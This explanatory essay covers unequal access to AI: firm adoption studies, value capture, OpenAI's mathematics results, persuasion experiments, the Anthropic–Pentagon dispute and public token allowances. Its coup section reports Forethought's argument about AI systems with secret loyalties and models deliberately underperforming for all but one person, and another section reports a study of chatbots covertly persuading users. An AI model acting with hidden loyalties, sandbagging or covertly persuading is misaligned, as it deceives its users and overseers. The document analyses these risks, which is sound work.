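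Records of business use don't settle how much practice with AI matters. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. Those that had joined by June 2025 were generating about four times as many tokens by March 2026. Practice may not explain this growth, because use sped up among old and new customers at the same time in early 2026. If practice had been the cause, each group should have sped up some months after it joined. Tokens also measure use rather than results, and all five researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. There is better evidence that knowing one's business helps. In the Kenyan trial, stronger and weaker entrepreneurs got very different results from the same AI adviser.

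Reorganised work is harder to copy than good instructions. An agent that drafts contracts in minutes saves a company little time if every draft still waits a week for a manager's approval. To gain more, the company has to change who checks what, retrain people and perhaps overrule a department that prefers the old system. A rival with the same model has to make these changes too.

The rival can copy some of what early users have learned, though. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which were told how other firms had reorganised production around AI. The start-ups that were told found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest. This suggests that firms overlook many uses on their own, which favours whoever finds them first, but that learning what other firms have done can close some of the gap. Start-ups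 have few old routines to change, so an established company would probably copy more slowly.

Private data can protect a leader better, because rivals often can't buy it. Suppose an insurer's agent has learned from 100,000 past claims and gets 10 percent of new ones wrong, and that four times as many claims would halve the error rate. An early adopter with 400,000 claims then has an error rate of 5 percent. If both insurers add 300,000 claims a year, their error rates after four years are 2.5 and 2.8 percent, and the lead has nearly disappeared. But if the early adopter's better service attracts all the new customers, it adds 600,000 claims a year and reaches 1.9 percent, while its rival stays at 10 percent. Sharp and colleagues describe this loop. It works only if customers notice the difference in quality and switch because of it.

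Customers may also stay with an early adopter out of habit or because they signed a long contract. Profits from the head start can pay for something durable, such as a new warehouse. But if a warehouse is worth building, a bank should be willing to lend a rival the money to build one too, so reinvested profit matters most among firms that can't easily borrow.

Latecomers also have advantages. If the price of a given capability falls fivefold in a year, a project that would cost $1 million in tokens at the start of the year would cost $200,000 at the end. An early adopter may also commit to one AI provider too soon and, Harvard Business School warns, be locked into the wrong platform six months or a year later.

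### Better firms adopt earlier

Early adopters often do better than other companies, but many were already doing better before they adopted. Chatterji and colleagues compared American listed companies with and without ChatGPT Enterprise, using figures for 2024. The median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. Companies in the top 5 percent of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt. Adopters also tended to have invested more per employee in research and in running their organisations by 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

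Earlier changes in how people work seem to matter too. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that moving to remote work led firms to hire more people with generative AI skills later on. Within a firm, the effect appeared in the jobs that had become remote.

Simply comparing profits would therefore attribute to AI differences that existed before it. Recent studies handle this problem in different ways, and some barely address it.

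### What happened to early adopters

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) followed large American companies from 2016 to 2025. Companies in the early stages of adopting AI were 1 to 3 percent less profitable than non-adopters, and the few that had built it deeply into their business were about 6 percent more profitable. But AI adoption had no significant link with revenue per employee, which is surprising if AI was making staff more productive. These results are associations, and perhaps profitable companies can afford bigger AI projects.

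*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of 809 American financial institutions, found that banks that used generative AI performed better than other banks. But when it compared the adopters with a weighted mix of other banks whose results had followed a similar path before adoption, it found that adoption lowered return on equity, the profit on shareholders' money, by 4.28 percentage points. A bank that had been earning 12 percent would have dropped below 8 percent. The paper attributes the loss to the early costs of bringing AI into the business. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because the effect is huge for a new software tool and interest rates also rose sharply in those years, which hurt some banks more than others.

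The most favourable estimate comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), which found that AI raised output per worker by 4 percent in the short run without reducing employment. Medium and large firms gained most, and investment in software, data and training helped. The paper used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, and predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rate of similar American firms. A European firm's management doesn't affect adoption in America, so good management shouldn't distort the estimate. The estimate would be misleading if the kinds of firm that adopted AI quickly in America were also growing faster in Europe for other reasons.

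Gains can also take years to arrive. Using census data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that industrial AI lowered productivity and profits at first but later raised performance, a pattern called a J-curve. Older businesses suffered most of the early losses. If newer AI follows the same pattern, early adopters will go through the decline and reach the gains before others do. Their lead will last until latecomers get through the same decline, which may take less time if they can learn from others' mistakes.

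Researchers can also compare firms by their exposure to AI instead of by whether they adopted it. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes grouping firms by the share of their pre-November 2022 payroll that went to occupations whose work generative AI can do. Suppose adoption is 10 percentage points higher in a more exposed group, and productivity there grows by an extra 0.5 percent. If exposure affects productivity only through AI use, the firms that adopted because of their exposure gained an average of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 percent. But exposed firms may already have been growing faster, and demand for digital services shifted after the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI.

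The average gain is also a poor guide to the risk for any one firm. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which compares research of this kind, includes a study of French firms in 2019. The study found that using AI made firms' productivity growth more volatile, mainly among those that bought their AI rather than developing it.

None of these results compares customers of an expensive tier with customers of a cheap one, or tracks whether a leader kept its advantage after rivals got the same model. Several also concern older kinds of AI than chatbots and agents. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) found that the effects of generative AI in survey and administrative data were modest compared with those in experiments, probably because organisations change slowly. The evidence is more consistent with large firms gaining a lead by reorganising around AI than with the first buyers of the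 best model gaining one, but it doesn't show that either lead lasts.

### Who captures the value

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo (2026) also argue that reorganisation matters more than having the newest model. They divide the AI business into three layers: companies that supply chips and other hardware, companies that develop models, and organisations that use them. They expect the hardware suppliers and the organisations using the models to capture most of the value.

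Developers are in a weak position because their customers can leave. A company can send its text to a different model by changing a setting, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. Cheap open-weight models also limit what developers can charge. When Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens, MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese model, cost $1.15. Developers also have to keep reinvesting what they earn, because the cost of training a frontier model grows roughly 2.4 times each year. The essay compares them to EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent the revenue on staying ahead and needed a rescue by 1980.

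Chip suppliers have the opposite advantage, because their customers have few alternatives. AI chips used 9 percent of the output of one advanced production process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2025, and are forecast to use 60 percent in 2026 and 90 percent in 2027. Newcomers can't quickly match the long-term contracts that Nvidia and the big cloud companies have with TSMC and memory chip makers.

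Organisations that use AI gain by changing how they work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority trying to detect fraud. Existing models can already compare declarations and find anomalies, but every decision against a taxpayer needs a legal justification, and the taxpayer can appeal. A better model removes neither constraint. They therefore think replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one adds little compared with redesigning work, having private data and having the authority to overcome resistance.

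Competition keeps the price of a top-tier model well below what it is worth to many customers, and OpenAI's quick response to Anthropic's price cut in November fits that view. But a firm that pays for the top tier gains no lasting advantage from the purchase alone, because its rivals can buy the same model at the same price. If the firm also faces strong competition for its own customers, those customers get most of the benefit, as in the example of the two order processors. A firm with a limited budget might then do better to reorganise around a cheaper model than to pay for the best one and change nothing.

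The argument is weakest for contests that a small difference in ability can decide and for tasks that older models can't do at all. On METR's recent trend, a six-month-old model can complete tasks only about a third as long as the newest model can. The argument also assumes that rivals can buy the same model, which is untrue when a developer approves some customers and refuses others. One reader of the essay argues that open-weight models are falling further behind, which would let developers charge more.

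Garicano and Saa-Requejo see a way developers could keep a lead. Google beat Microsoft in search because more searches led to better results, which attracted more searches. Coding tools might work the same way. They think this is less likely where customers keep their own data, since business contracts usually forbid developers from training on it.

### Mathematics as a test

OpenAI used a model that nobody outside the company could buy to work on mathematics, and published the results. It began training the model on August 28, 2026. By September 21, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

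On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI included a complete Lean proof for 42 percent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt.

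Other mathematicians could not do the same because OpenAI was not selling the model. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, 4,000 attempts for 372 results would bring the cost to about $1,100 to $11,000 per result, which many university departments could have afforded. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release the model.

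The head start had one lasting effect, which is that a doctoral student who gets the same model a few months later can no longer be the first to solve the problems OpenAI has solved. Young mathematicians build careers on being first. The results themselves give OpenAI little continuing advantage, because anyone can build on a published theorem. OpenAI shared less about its methods, and published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

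Many young mathematicians were already losing confidence before the October release. For *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers between September 17 and October 8. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, so the release can't explain the figure, though the Navier–Stokes result in September may have contributed. The survey spread through mailing lists and word of mouth, which may have attracted people with strong views, and the researchers warn against treating it as rigorous data.

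Inequality in access to computing was one of the three concerns that respondents shared most widely, whatever they thought of AI in general. One respondent feared that the job market would become a class struggle between people who could afford the strongest models and people who couldn't. Among the 181 respondents who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62 percent used their own money, sometimes alongside other funding.

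But many of the harms respondents described would remain if everyone had the same model. One research group had chosen to work on a problem with little help from AI. A visiting student heard about it and sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Other respondents had stopped sharing unfinished work, or avoided well-known problems in case somebody solved them with a single prompt. Wider access would let more people solve problems this way. Respondents also feared that universities would buy tokens instead of hiring postdoctoral researchers, and some no longer saw the point of finding proofs that AI could find faster.

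The number of people who can have a career in mathematics depends partly on what AI can do, and unequal access to AI affects who those people are. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 posts, and universities cut the posts to 12 because AI can do more of the research. Those eight posts would be lost even if everyone had equal access to the models. If hiring committees still count papers, unequal access would then affect who gets the remaining 12.

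The survey had no question that separated these causes, but AI's ability to do research probably explains more of the respondents' pessimism than unequal access to it does. Few mathematicians would lose their jobs because of unequal access if AI could not do research. Now that it can, equal access would make competition for the remaining posts fairer, but mathematicians' work would be just as easy to automate.

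OpenAI has since made paid access cheaper for academics. In July, it announced free access for 100,000 researchers. By August 10, it had received more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats and decided to choose the first 10,000 by lottery, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). In November, it raised the planned total to 200,000 researchers and offered the next group ChatGPT Plus, according to *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. Plus includes OpenAI's best public model but not its internal ones.

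The lottery could also help show whether a head start lasts. Researchers could compare the winners' later publications and jobs with those of eligible applicants who missed the first round and got the same access months afterwards.

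## When unequal access becomes power over others

A firm that stays ahead of its rivals makes more money than they do, but it can't give them orders. Better AI could still lead to power over other people in several ways, and these ways require very different gaps in access.

### Market power, political influence and coercion

Market power is the ability to raise prices or worsen a product without losing most customers. A firm could get it by having a better model for long enough to drive its competitors out of business, or by having one that competitors aren't allowed to buy. A lead of a few weeks seldom gives a firm market power, because competitors that survive can then buy the same model and win their customers back.

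A group can gain political influence, the ability to change what voters and officials decide, without having a better model than everyone else. A rich lobbying group can have agents study every bill and write to every legislator, while a poor group with the same model may be able to afford this for only one bill.

Coercive power is the ability to make people obey, for example by force or by taking over something they need, such as the electricity grid. A group that relied on AI to gain this power would need a capability that the army, the police and the grid's operators could not defend against. A slightly better model would rarely be enough if the defenders had good models too.

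### Differences of degree and exclusive access

Price tiers give some buyers more access than others, but regulators, journalists and political opponents can buy the same plans as the company they want to check. Suppose a regulator makes a company hand over 100 million tokens of records, or roughly 150,000 pages. Having GPT-6.2 Astra read them all once costs $800 at its standard price. The regulator can still find what is in the records even if the company spends a thousand times as much on AI.

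A difference of degree can still be large enough to matter. If a company runs 10,000 AI agents and its regulator runs ten, the company can file objections and appeals faster than officials can answer them. That would give the company a good deal of influence over how the law applies to it. But the legislature could correct this by giving the regulator more money.

When a small group has exclusive access to a model, those who could check the group can't buy the same capability at any price and may not know it exists. This can happen when a developer keeps a model for its own staff, or approves only customers who have no reason to check the developer. Price tiers don't create this situation by themselves, because the seller serves anyone who pays.

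### Persuading voters

Researchers have tested AI's political influence more directly than its other routes to power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade a total of 6,923 participants in text chats. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still shifted participants' agreement 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 0-to-100 scale.

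In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by less than 7 pence.

The AI systems persuaded people mainly by providing more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Since cheap models can also write quickly and at length, a campaign may not need the most expensive tier. However, the experiments were designed to compare AI with people, not cheap models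 with expensive ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which such persuasion could concentrate power. Rich campaigns, companies and governments could deploy the best systems on a larger scale than their opponents. Even if everyone had the same systems, the suppliers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

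The AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect after about four and a half months.

A company that controls a popular chatbot could also try to persuade its users without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot they built and 3,160 registered voters in three American states. Everyone used the normal version for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation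 at the end.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert chatbot had few openings to raise the subject and did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten participants never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark may be much less persuasive than a long discussion.

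A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. If half of all voters use one chatbot and the 1-point estimate is right, covert persuasion through that chatbot would shift the overall vote by half a point. A campaign that got 1 percent of voters into an open conversation and moved 21 of every 100 would shift it by only about a fifth of a point. By this calculation, the supplier of a popular chatbot could have more influence than a campaign with a much more persuasive method, because its chatbot already reaches so many voters.

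But the 95 percent confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on the vote could be zero. The researchers also chose an issue on which few people have firm views, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. On the other hand, they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model specifically to persuade.

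Such a company would also risk discovery. Participants given the covert version were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, although they used it as much as the others did. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

### How a small group could seize power

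In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, take over a country without persuading anyone to support them. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

They argue that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to obey. AI could remove this check in three ways. Governments and armies could replace people with AI systems that obey a single leader. Someone could build AI systems that appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to their builder. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in fields useful for a coup, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. If everyone had these capabilities, rival groups could still hold one another in check.

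Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect fewer organisations to develop frontier AI in future. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can afford to do it. The first developer to automate AI research could also pull far ahead of the others. A government might also merge several projects into one for security reasons.

They also expect access to narrow within each organisation, with companies restricting even their own employees as models become more dangerous. A chief executive could claim an exemption, and a head of state might demand access on grounds of national security. AI researchers need powerful models to do their work today, but if AI replaced them, only a few senior people might still have access. Those people could also hide how capable their models were.

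Exclusive access to superior AI would worsen two other dangers, AI systems that obey one leader and AI systems with secret loyalties. A head of state could ask a superior AI adviser how to get obedient systems into the army, and whether those systems were loyal enough for a coup. A chief executive could use AI to insert secret loyalties into other models that auditors with weaker models would fail to find. Secret loyalties could also create exclusive access. If a model did its best work for one person and deliberately underperformed for everyone else, that person would have a capability nobody else had, even though everyone seemed to be using the same model.

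According to Forethought, a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop other forces from intervening. A group with exclusive access to frontier AI might hack the army's existing autonomous weapons, or secretly design and build its own. It might also seize power more slowly, using AI to plan propaganda and find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

### What Mythos changed

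Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview a year after Forethought published its argument. The model is good evidence for part of that argument, because it showed that AI could match all but the most skilled people at hacking, one of the fields on Forethought's list. A few people with such a model could attack many computer systems at once, which would previously have taken a large team. That would remove a safeguard, because any member of a team might warn the authorities or refuse to take part.

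But being able to disrupt computer systems is far from enough to rule a country. In 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup, and a better hacking tool doesn't make them more so. A model that is good at finding software flaws may still be poor at designing weapons or planning a takeover.

The evidence from 2026 gives less support to the idea that one developer will pull far ahead. OpenAI reported competitive results on a hacking test 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and open-weight models trail the frontier by months rather than years. Several companies were still competing at the frontier in December. But this part of the argument mainly concerns a later period, when AI would do most AI research and progress might be so fast that an 80-day lead would matter far more.

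The evidence on access within companies is mixed. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with outside organisations, including competitors, within weeks. A company that wanted to keep the capability for itself would not have done that. The partners could also fix flaws that someone planning a coup might have exploited.

However, Anthropic decided which systems to protect first, so anyone who wanted to keep a target vulnerable would have a reason to influence or infiltrate the company. OpenAI has also had a model that only some of its employees could use. None of these cases involves one executive with private, unmonitored access, but outsiders would probably not hear of one that did.

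OpenAI and Anthropic's work on cryptography in December 2026 came closer to exclusive access than anything a price tier creates. Cryptography protects bank payments, private messages and government secrets, so someone who could secretly break it would have great power over other people. The two companies had found weaknesses in it and told the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency then asked both to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

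In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The companies seem to have known of these weaknesses before the government did, although an intelligence agency may have known of some and kept quiet. For a time, a few people at two companies had knowledge that the officials able to hold them in check apparently lacked. The companies gave up that advantage by reporting their findings, but the public can't see those findings and so can't judge whether the threat is small. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, writing that month, argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.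 If that is right, exclusive knowledge won't last long, but the people who hold it could do serious damage before others catch up.

### Depending on a supplier

A supplier can have power over customers who already have its best model, because it can take the model away, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 in June.

The power a supplier gains from being able to cut off access depends on the customer's next best option. Suppose a company gains $1 million a year from using a model, and switching to another would cost $50,000. If a rival sells an equally good model, the supplier can extract at most $50,000 by threatening to cut off access, because the customer would switch rather than concede more. If the only alternative is an older model that would bring in $600,000 a year, the customer would lose $450,000 in the first year by switching and might accept almost any demand that cost less.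 If there were no alternative, the supplier could extract up to $1 million a year.

The most important dispute over such dependence involved the US Department of War (the Pentagon). Its contract with Anthropic barred it from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and Anthropic refused to relax these terms. In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the department's supply chain, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it, even on non-military work, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

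Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, a California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one for the opposite conclusion about the designation under the other law.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority based its reasoning on Anthropic's influence over its own model. Restrictions the company builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The department and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way abroad. The majority concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would work when needed, and that this was a security risk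 under the law.

The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt it or deny its use, among other things. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority held that the supplier's motive doesn't matter, so an openly stated restriction can count as manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), she objected that any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable would now count as a risk. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

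A supplier can have power over a customer by deciding what the next version of its model will refuse to do. The danger the majority saw did not depend on Anthropic being able to switch Claude off remotely. The Northern District of California found that the company had no back door into a model once a customer had deployed it. At the appeal hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, suggested setting aside the worry about a "kill switch" because the department would still have an unpredictable model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned that Anthropic might impose new restrictions in future.

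The government was reasonably concerned that an army can't plan an operation around a tool that may refuse a task halfway through. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that controls how the military may lawfully use its product. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and had backed the department in court. Responding to the same concern at the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could stop buying the model if it didn't trust it. That would have ended the department's dependence without banning its contractors from using Claude.

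Each side depended on the other. The department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months even as it barred contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Within a few days, the government could threaten a leading AI developer with losses this large, so frontier developers in the United States are not yet beyond government control.

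For the same reason, the ruling may increase the risk of a coup led by a head of state. Forethought recommends that developers include rules against helping with coups in their models and their government contracts. Under the majority's reading, a government could treat a supplier that insisted on such rules as a security risk. Removing a supplier's restrictions makes an army less dependent on that supplier, but it also removes one reason an AI system might refuse an unlawful order. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought weighing such risks was up to the president and the secretary of war.

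On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### Countries that buy their AI

A country without its own frontier developer depends on foreign companies and on the government that regulates them. In *Cut Off*, an essay from spring 2026, Leicht expected the United States and its developers to restrict foreign access for three reasons. Developers would want to prevent misuse and stop competitors from copying their models. They would also lack the computing power to serve everyone, and might serve American customers first. Finally, the US government would learn to use access as leverage, for instance in trade negotiations. Leicht expected most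 foreign customers to get only limited products, and to receive full access to a model when its successor was already on the way.

By December, only part of this had come true. Foreign customers lost access to Fable in June but soon regained it. But the US government still has a say in who gets Anthropic's highest level of security access. Leicht had also expected each new frontier model to cost more than the last, whereas Mythos became much cheaper.

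In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Leicht argues that people in other countries have more to fear from AI than Americans do. If AI destroys American jobs, American voters can demand that their government tax or regulate the companies responsible. People in the 193 countries without a frontier developer have no such leverage over those companies. Criminals could still use AI against them, and their exporters would still have to compete with firms that use better AI.

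Leicht's main concern is relative decline. Suppose two countries have economies of the same size today. One has the best AI and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other grows by 2 percent. After 20 years, the slower country's economy is nearly 50 percent larger than it was, but only 56 percent as large as the other's. Its people live better than before, but it has less to offer in trade and less money for defence than the faster-growing country, so it may have to accept terms it could once have refused.

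Leicht warns that trying to become self-sufficient in AI could make this worse. If a government makes its companies buy inferior domestic AI, their products become less competitive, and the government then has to protect those industries too. Leicht thinks such countries should instead secure access to American AI and build up industries that the AI economy needs, such as chip-making equipment or advanced manufacturing.

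All this assumes, as Leicht acknowledges, that AI keeps improving quickly and that American developers take most of the gains. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect much of the value to go to the organisations that use AI and the companies that supply the hardware. If they are right, a country with good hospitals, factories and public services could do well with models it buys from abroad.

The main reply to Leicht is that open-weight models are good enough to keep a country independent. A government that has downloaded one can still use it to translate documents, answer citizens' questions and write software, even if it loses access to all newer models. A usable fallback limits what a foreign supplier can demand of a government, just as it limits what a supplier can demand of a company. A country can therefore gain bargaining power from an open-weight model even while using an American one every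 day.

Leicht rejects this reply because whether a model is good enough often depends on which models others have. A six-month-old model may be fine for running a tax office but inadequate for stopping attackers who have the newest one. It may likewise be inadequate for financial trading or military planning against rivals with a newer model. Leicht also doubts that near-frontier open-weight models will keep appearing, since their developers have fewer chips and Chinese companies seemed to be moving away from publishing weights. So far, developers have continued to release such models, including developers in China.

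Both positions are plausible for different uses. For most public services and ordinary business, an open-weight model gives a country a lot of protection against being cut off, but it gives much less for defence against a well-equipped opponent. In either case, the country also needs somewhere to run the model. If its ministries rent computers from an American cloud company, they depend on the owner of the chips instead of the model's developer.

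## Ways to widen access

Governments could widen access by paying for people's tokens, by regulating how developers treat their customers, or by supporting open-weight models. Developers could also let more people use the models they hold back. Wheeler (2026), in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, warns that falling prices alone won't close the gap in access. Price trends support this warning, since the price of any given capability falls quickly but the price of the best available model often doesn't.

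### A public token allowance

In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes using up the allowance on ChatGPT's $20 plan and having to wait hours or even days for more. O'Malley has a middle-class income but can't easily justify $100 a month for five times the allowance, and worries about what such limits would mean for poorer people if everyday life came to depend on AI agents.

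*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a "Token Floor" for the United States. Congress would create a fund, the Treasury would negotiate bulk prices with certified AI companies, and every American would get a monthly allowance to spend on any certified model. Frazier imagines a landlord's lawyer using AI to draft an eviction notice against a restaurant owner whose free chatbot stops after five exchanges. The allowance would mainly narrow the gap in how much AI people can use. It would narrow the gap in quality only if it covered the strongest models.

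The evidence that this would help a tenant in court is indirect. Frazier notes that legal representation in removal proceedings makes removal 35 percentage points less likely, but that finding doesn't cover chatbots. Frazier also cites a study in which law professors preferred AI's answers to complex legal questions over their colleagues' answers 75 percent of the time. A tenant with a good answer still has to put it in the right form and file it on time.

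Frazier wants people to choose their own supplier so that the programme doesn't become a subsidy for one company. Sam Altman's similar idea, "Universal Basic Compute", would give every citizen a monthly share of a future OpenAI model, which would leave OpenAI in control. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested an auction instead, but that wouldn't guarantee anyone access.

If people can choose any model, the allowance has to be in dollars, because token prices differ so much between models. An allowance in tokens would give everyone a reason to pick the most expensive model. For agent tasks that each read 2 million tokens and write 200,000, $10 a month at standard API rates would pay for about 15 tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna, fewer than two on GPT-6.2 Sol, and less than half of one on GPT-6.2 Astra.

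### What an allowance would cost

Suppose a government gives each of 10 million adults enough tokens for five such tasks a month, or 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. On Astra, this costs 10 × $8 + 1 × $40 = $120 per person per month. On Luna, it costs 10 × $0.20 + 1 × $1.20 = $3.20. The last column shows the cost for 260 million people, roughly the adult population of the United States.

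| Model | Per person per month | 10 million people, per year | 260 million people, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $3.20 | $384 million | $10 billion |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $30 | $3.6 billion | $94 billion |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $120 | $14.4 billion | $374 billion |

The US programme E-Rate, which helps schools and libraries pay for internet access, spends about $2 billion a year and has a cap of roughly $5 billion, according to Community Networks' *Trump FCC Kills Popular Program That Brought Free Wi-Fi*. A Luna allowance for 10 million people would cost about a fifth of what E-Rate spends, and an Astra allowance would cost nearly three times E-Rate's cap. Even with the Astra allowance, recipients would have far less to spend on AI than employees of rich companies. Uber has reportedly capped its AI spending at $1,500 per employee a month (Fortune, 2026), more than twelve times the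 Astra allowance.

The government might not have to pay the full price. If nine-tenths of the input is repeated text, OpenAI's caching prices cut the cost of each Astra task from $24 to $10.72. Five tasks a month would then cost $53.60 per person, or about $6.4 billion a year for 10 million people. As a large buyer, the government could also bargain. Evans's *Ways to think about token pricing* cites reported gross margins of 40 to 50 percent on inference. At a 50 percent margin, bargaining the price down to the cost of running the model would cut the annual bill from $14.4 billion to $7.2 billion, even without caching. But developers also need that margin to help pay for training the next model, so they would resist selling a large share of their tokens at cost.

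Buying ChatGPT Plus subscriptions at $20 a month for all 10 million people would cost $2.4 billion a year, a sixth of what the allowance would cost at uncached API prices. The subscriptions would give people access to Astra, with usage limits, but would also tie them to OpenAI, which Frazier wants to avoid.

Prices can change faster than a public budget. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent on July 30 (Tunguz, 2026, *There's not enough AI*). Before the cut, the Luna allowance would have cost $1.9 billion a year, and a government that had signed a long contract at that price would have greatly overpaid.

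An allowance could also go largely unused, as free tutors did in schools. If recipients used a fifth of their tokens and the government paid only for those, the uncached Astra bill would fall to $2.9 billion, but the programme would have done little for most people.

### Where the money could come from

Frazier suggests two sources of money: a levy on the revenue of frontier developers above a certain size, and the Universal Service Fund, which already pays for E-Rate. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that the fund is constitutional, according to NPR's *No internet, no screen time?*. But moving its money to tokens could take internet connections away from people who need them to use AI.

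A third source is a token tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) describe it in *Position* as a percentage that AI companies add to the price of tokens and pay to the government. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to $1 of tokens. The paper is mainly about the wage taxes governments will lose if AI replaces workers, but a government could spend revenue from the token tax on access.

The country where people use the AI would collect the tax, wherever the developer keeps its computers. That would let countries without an AI industry raise money from foreign developers, though not much if few of their people pay for AI.

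To collect the tax, a government has to know how many tokens each company sold. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies that run the models check this in up to three stages:

1. The cloud company checks the developer's token count from outside, without access to the model's inner workings.
2. If that doesn't work, it applies a standard rate based on average use.
3. If that fails too, it inspects how the model produced its answers.

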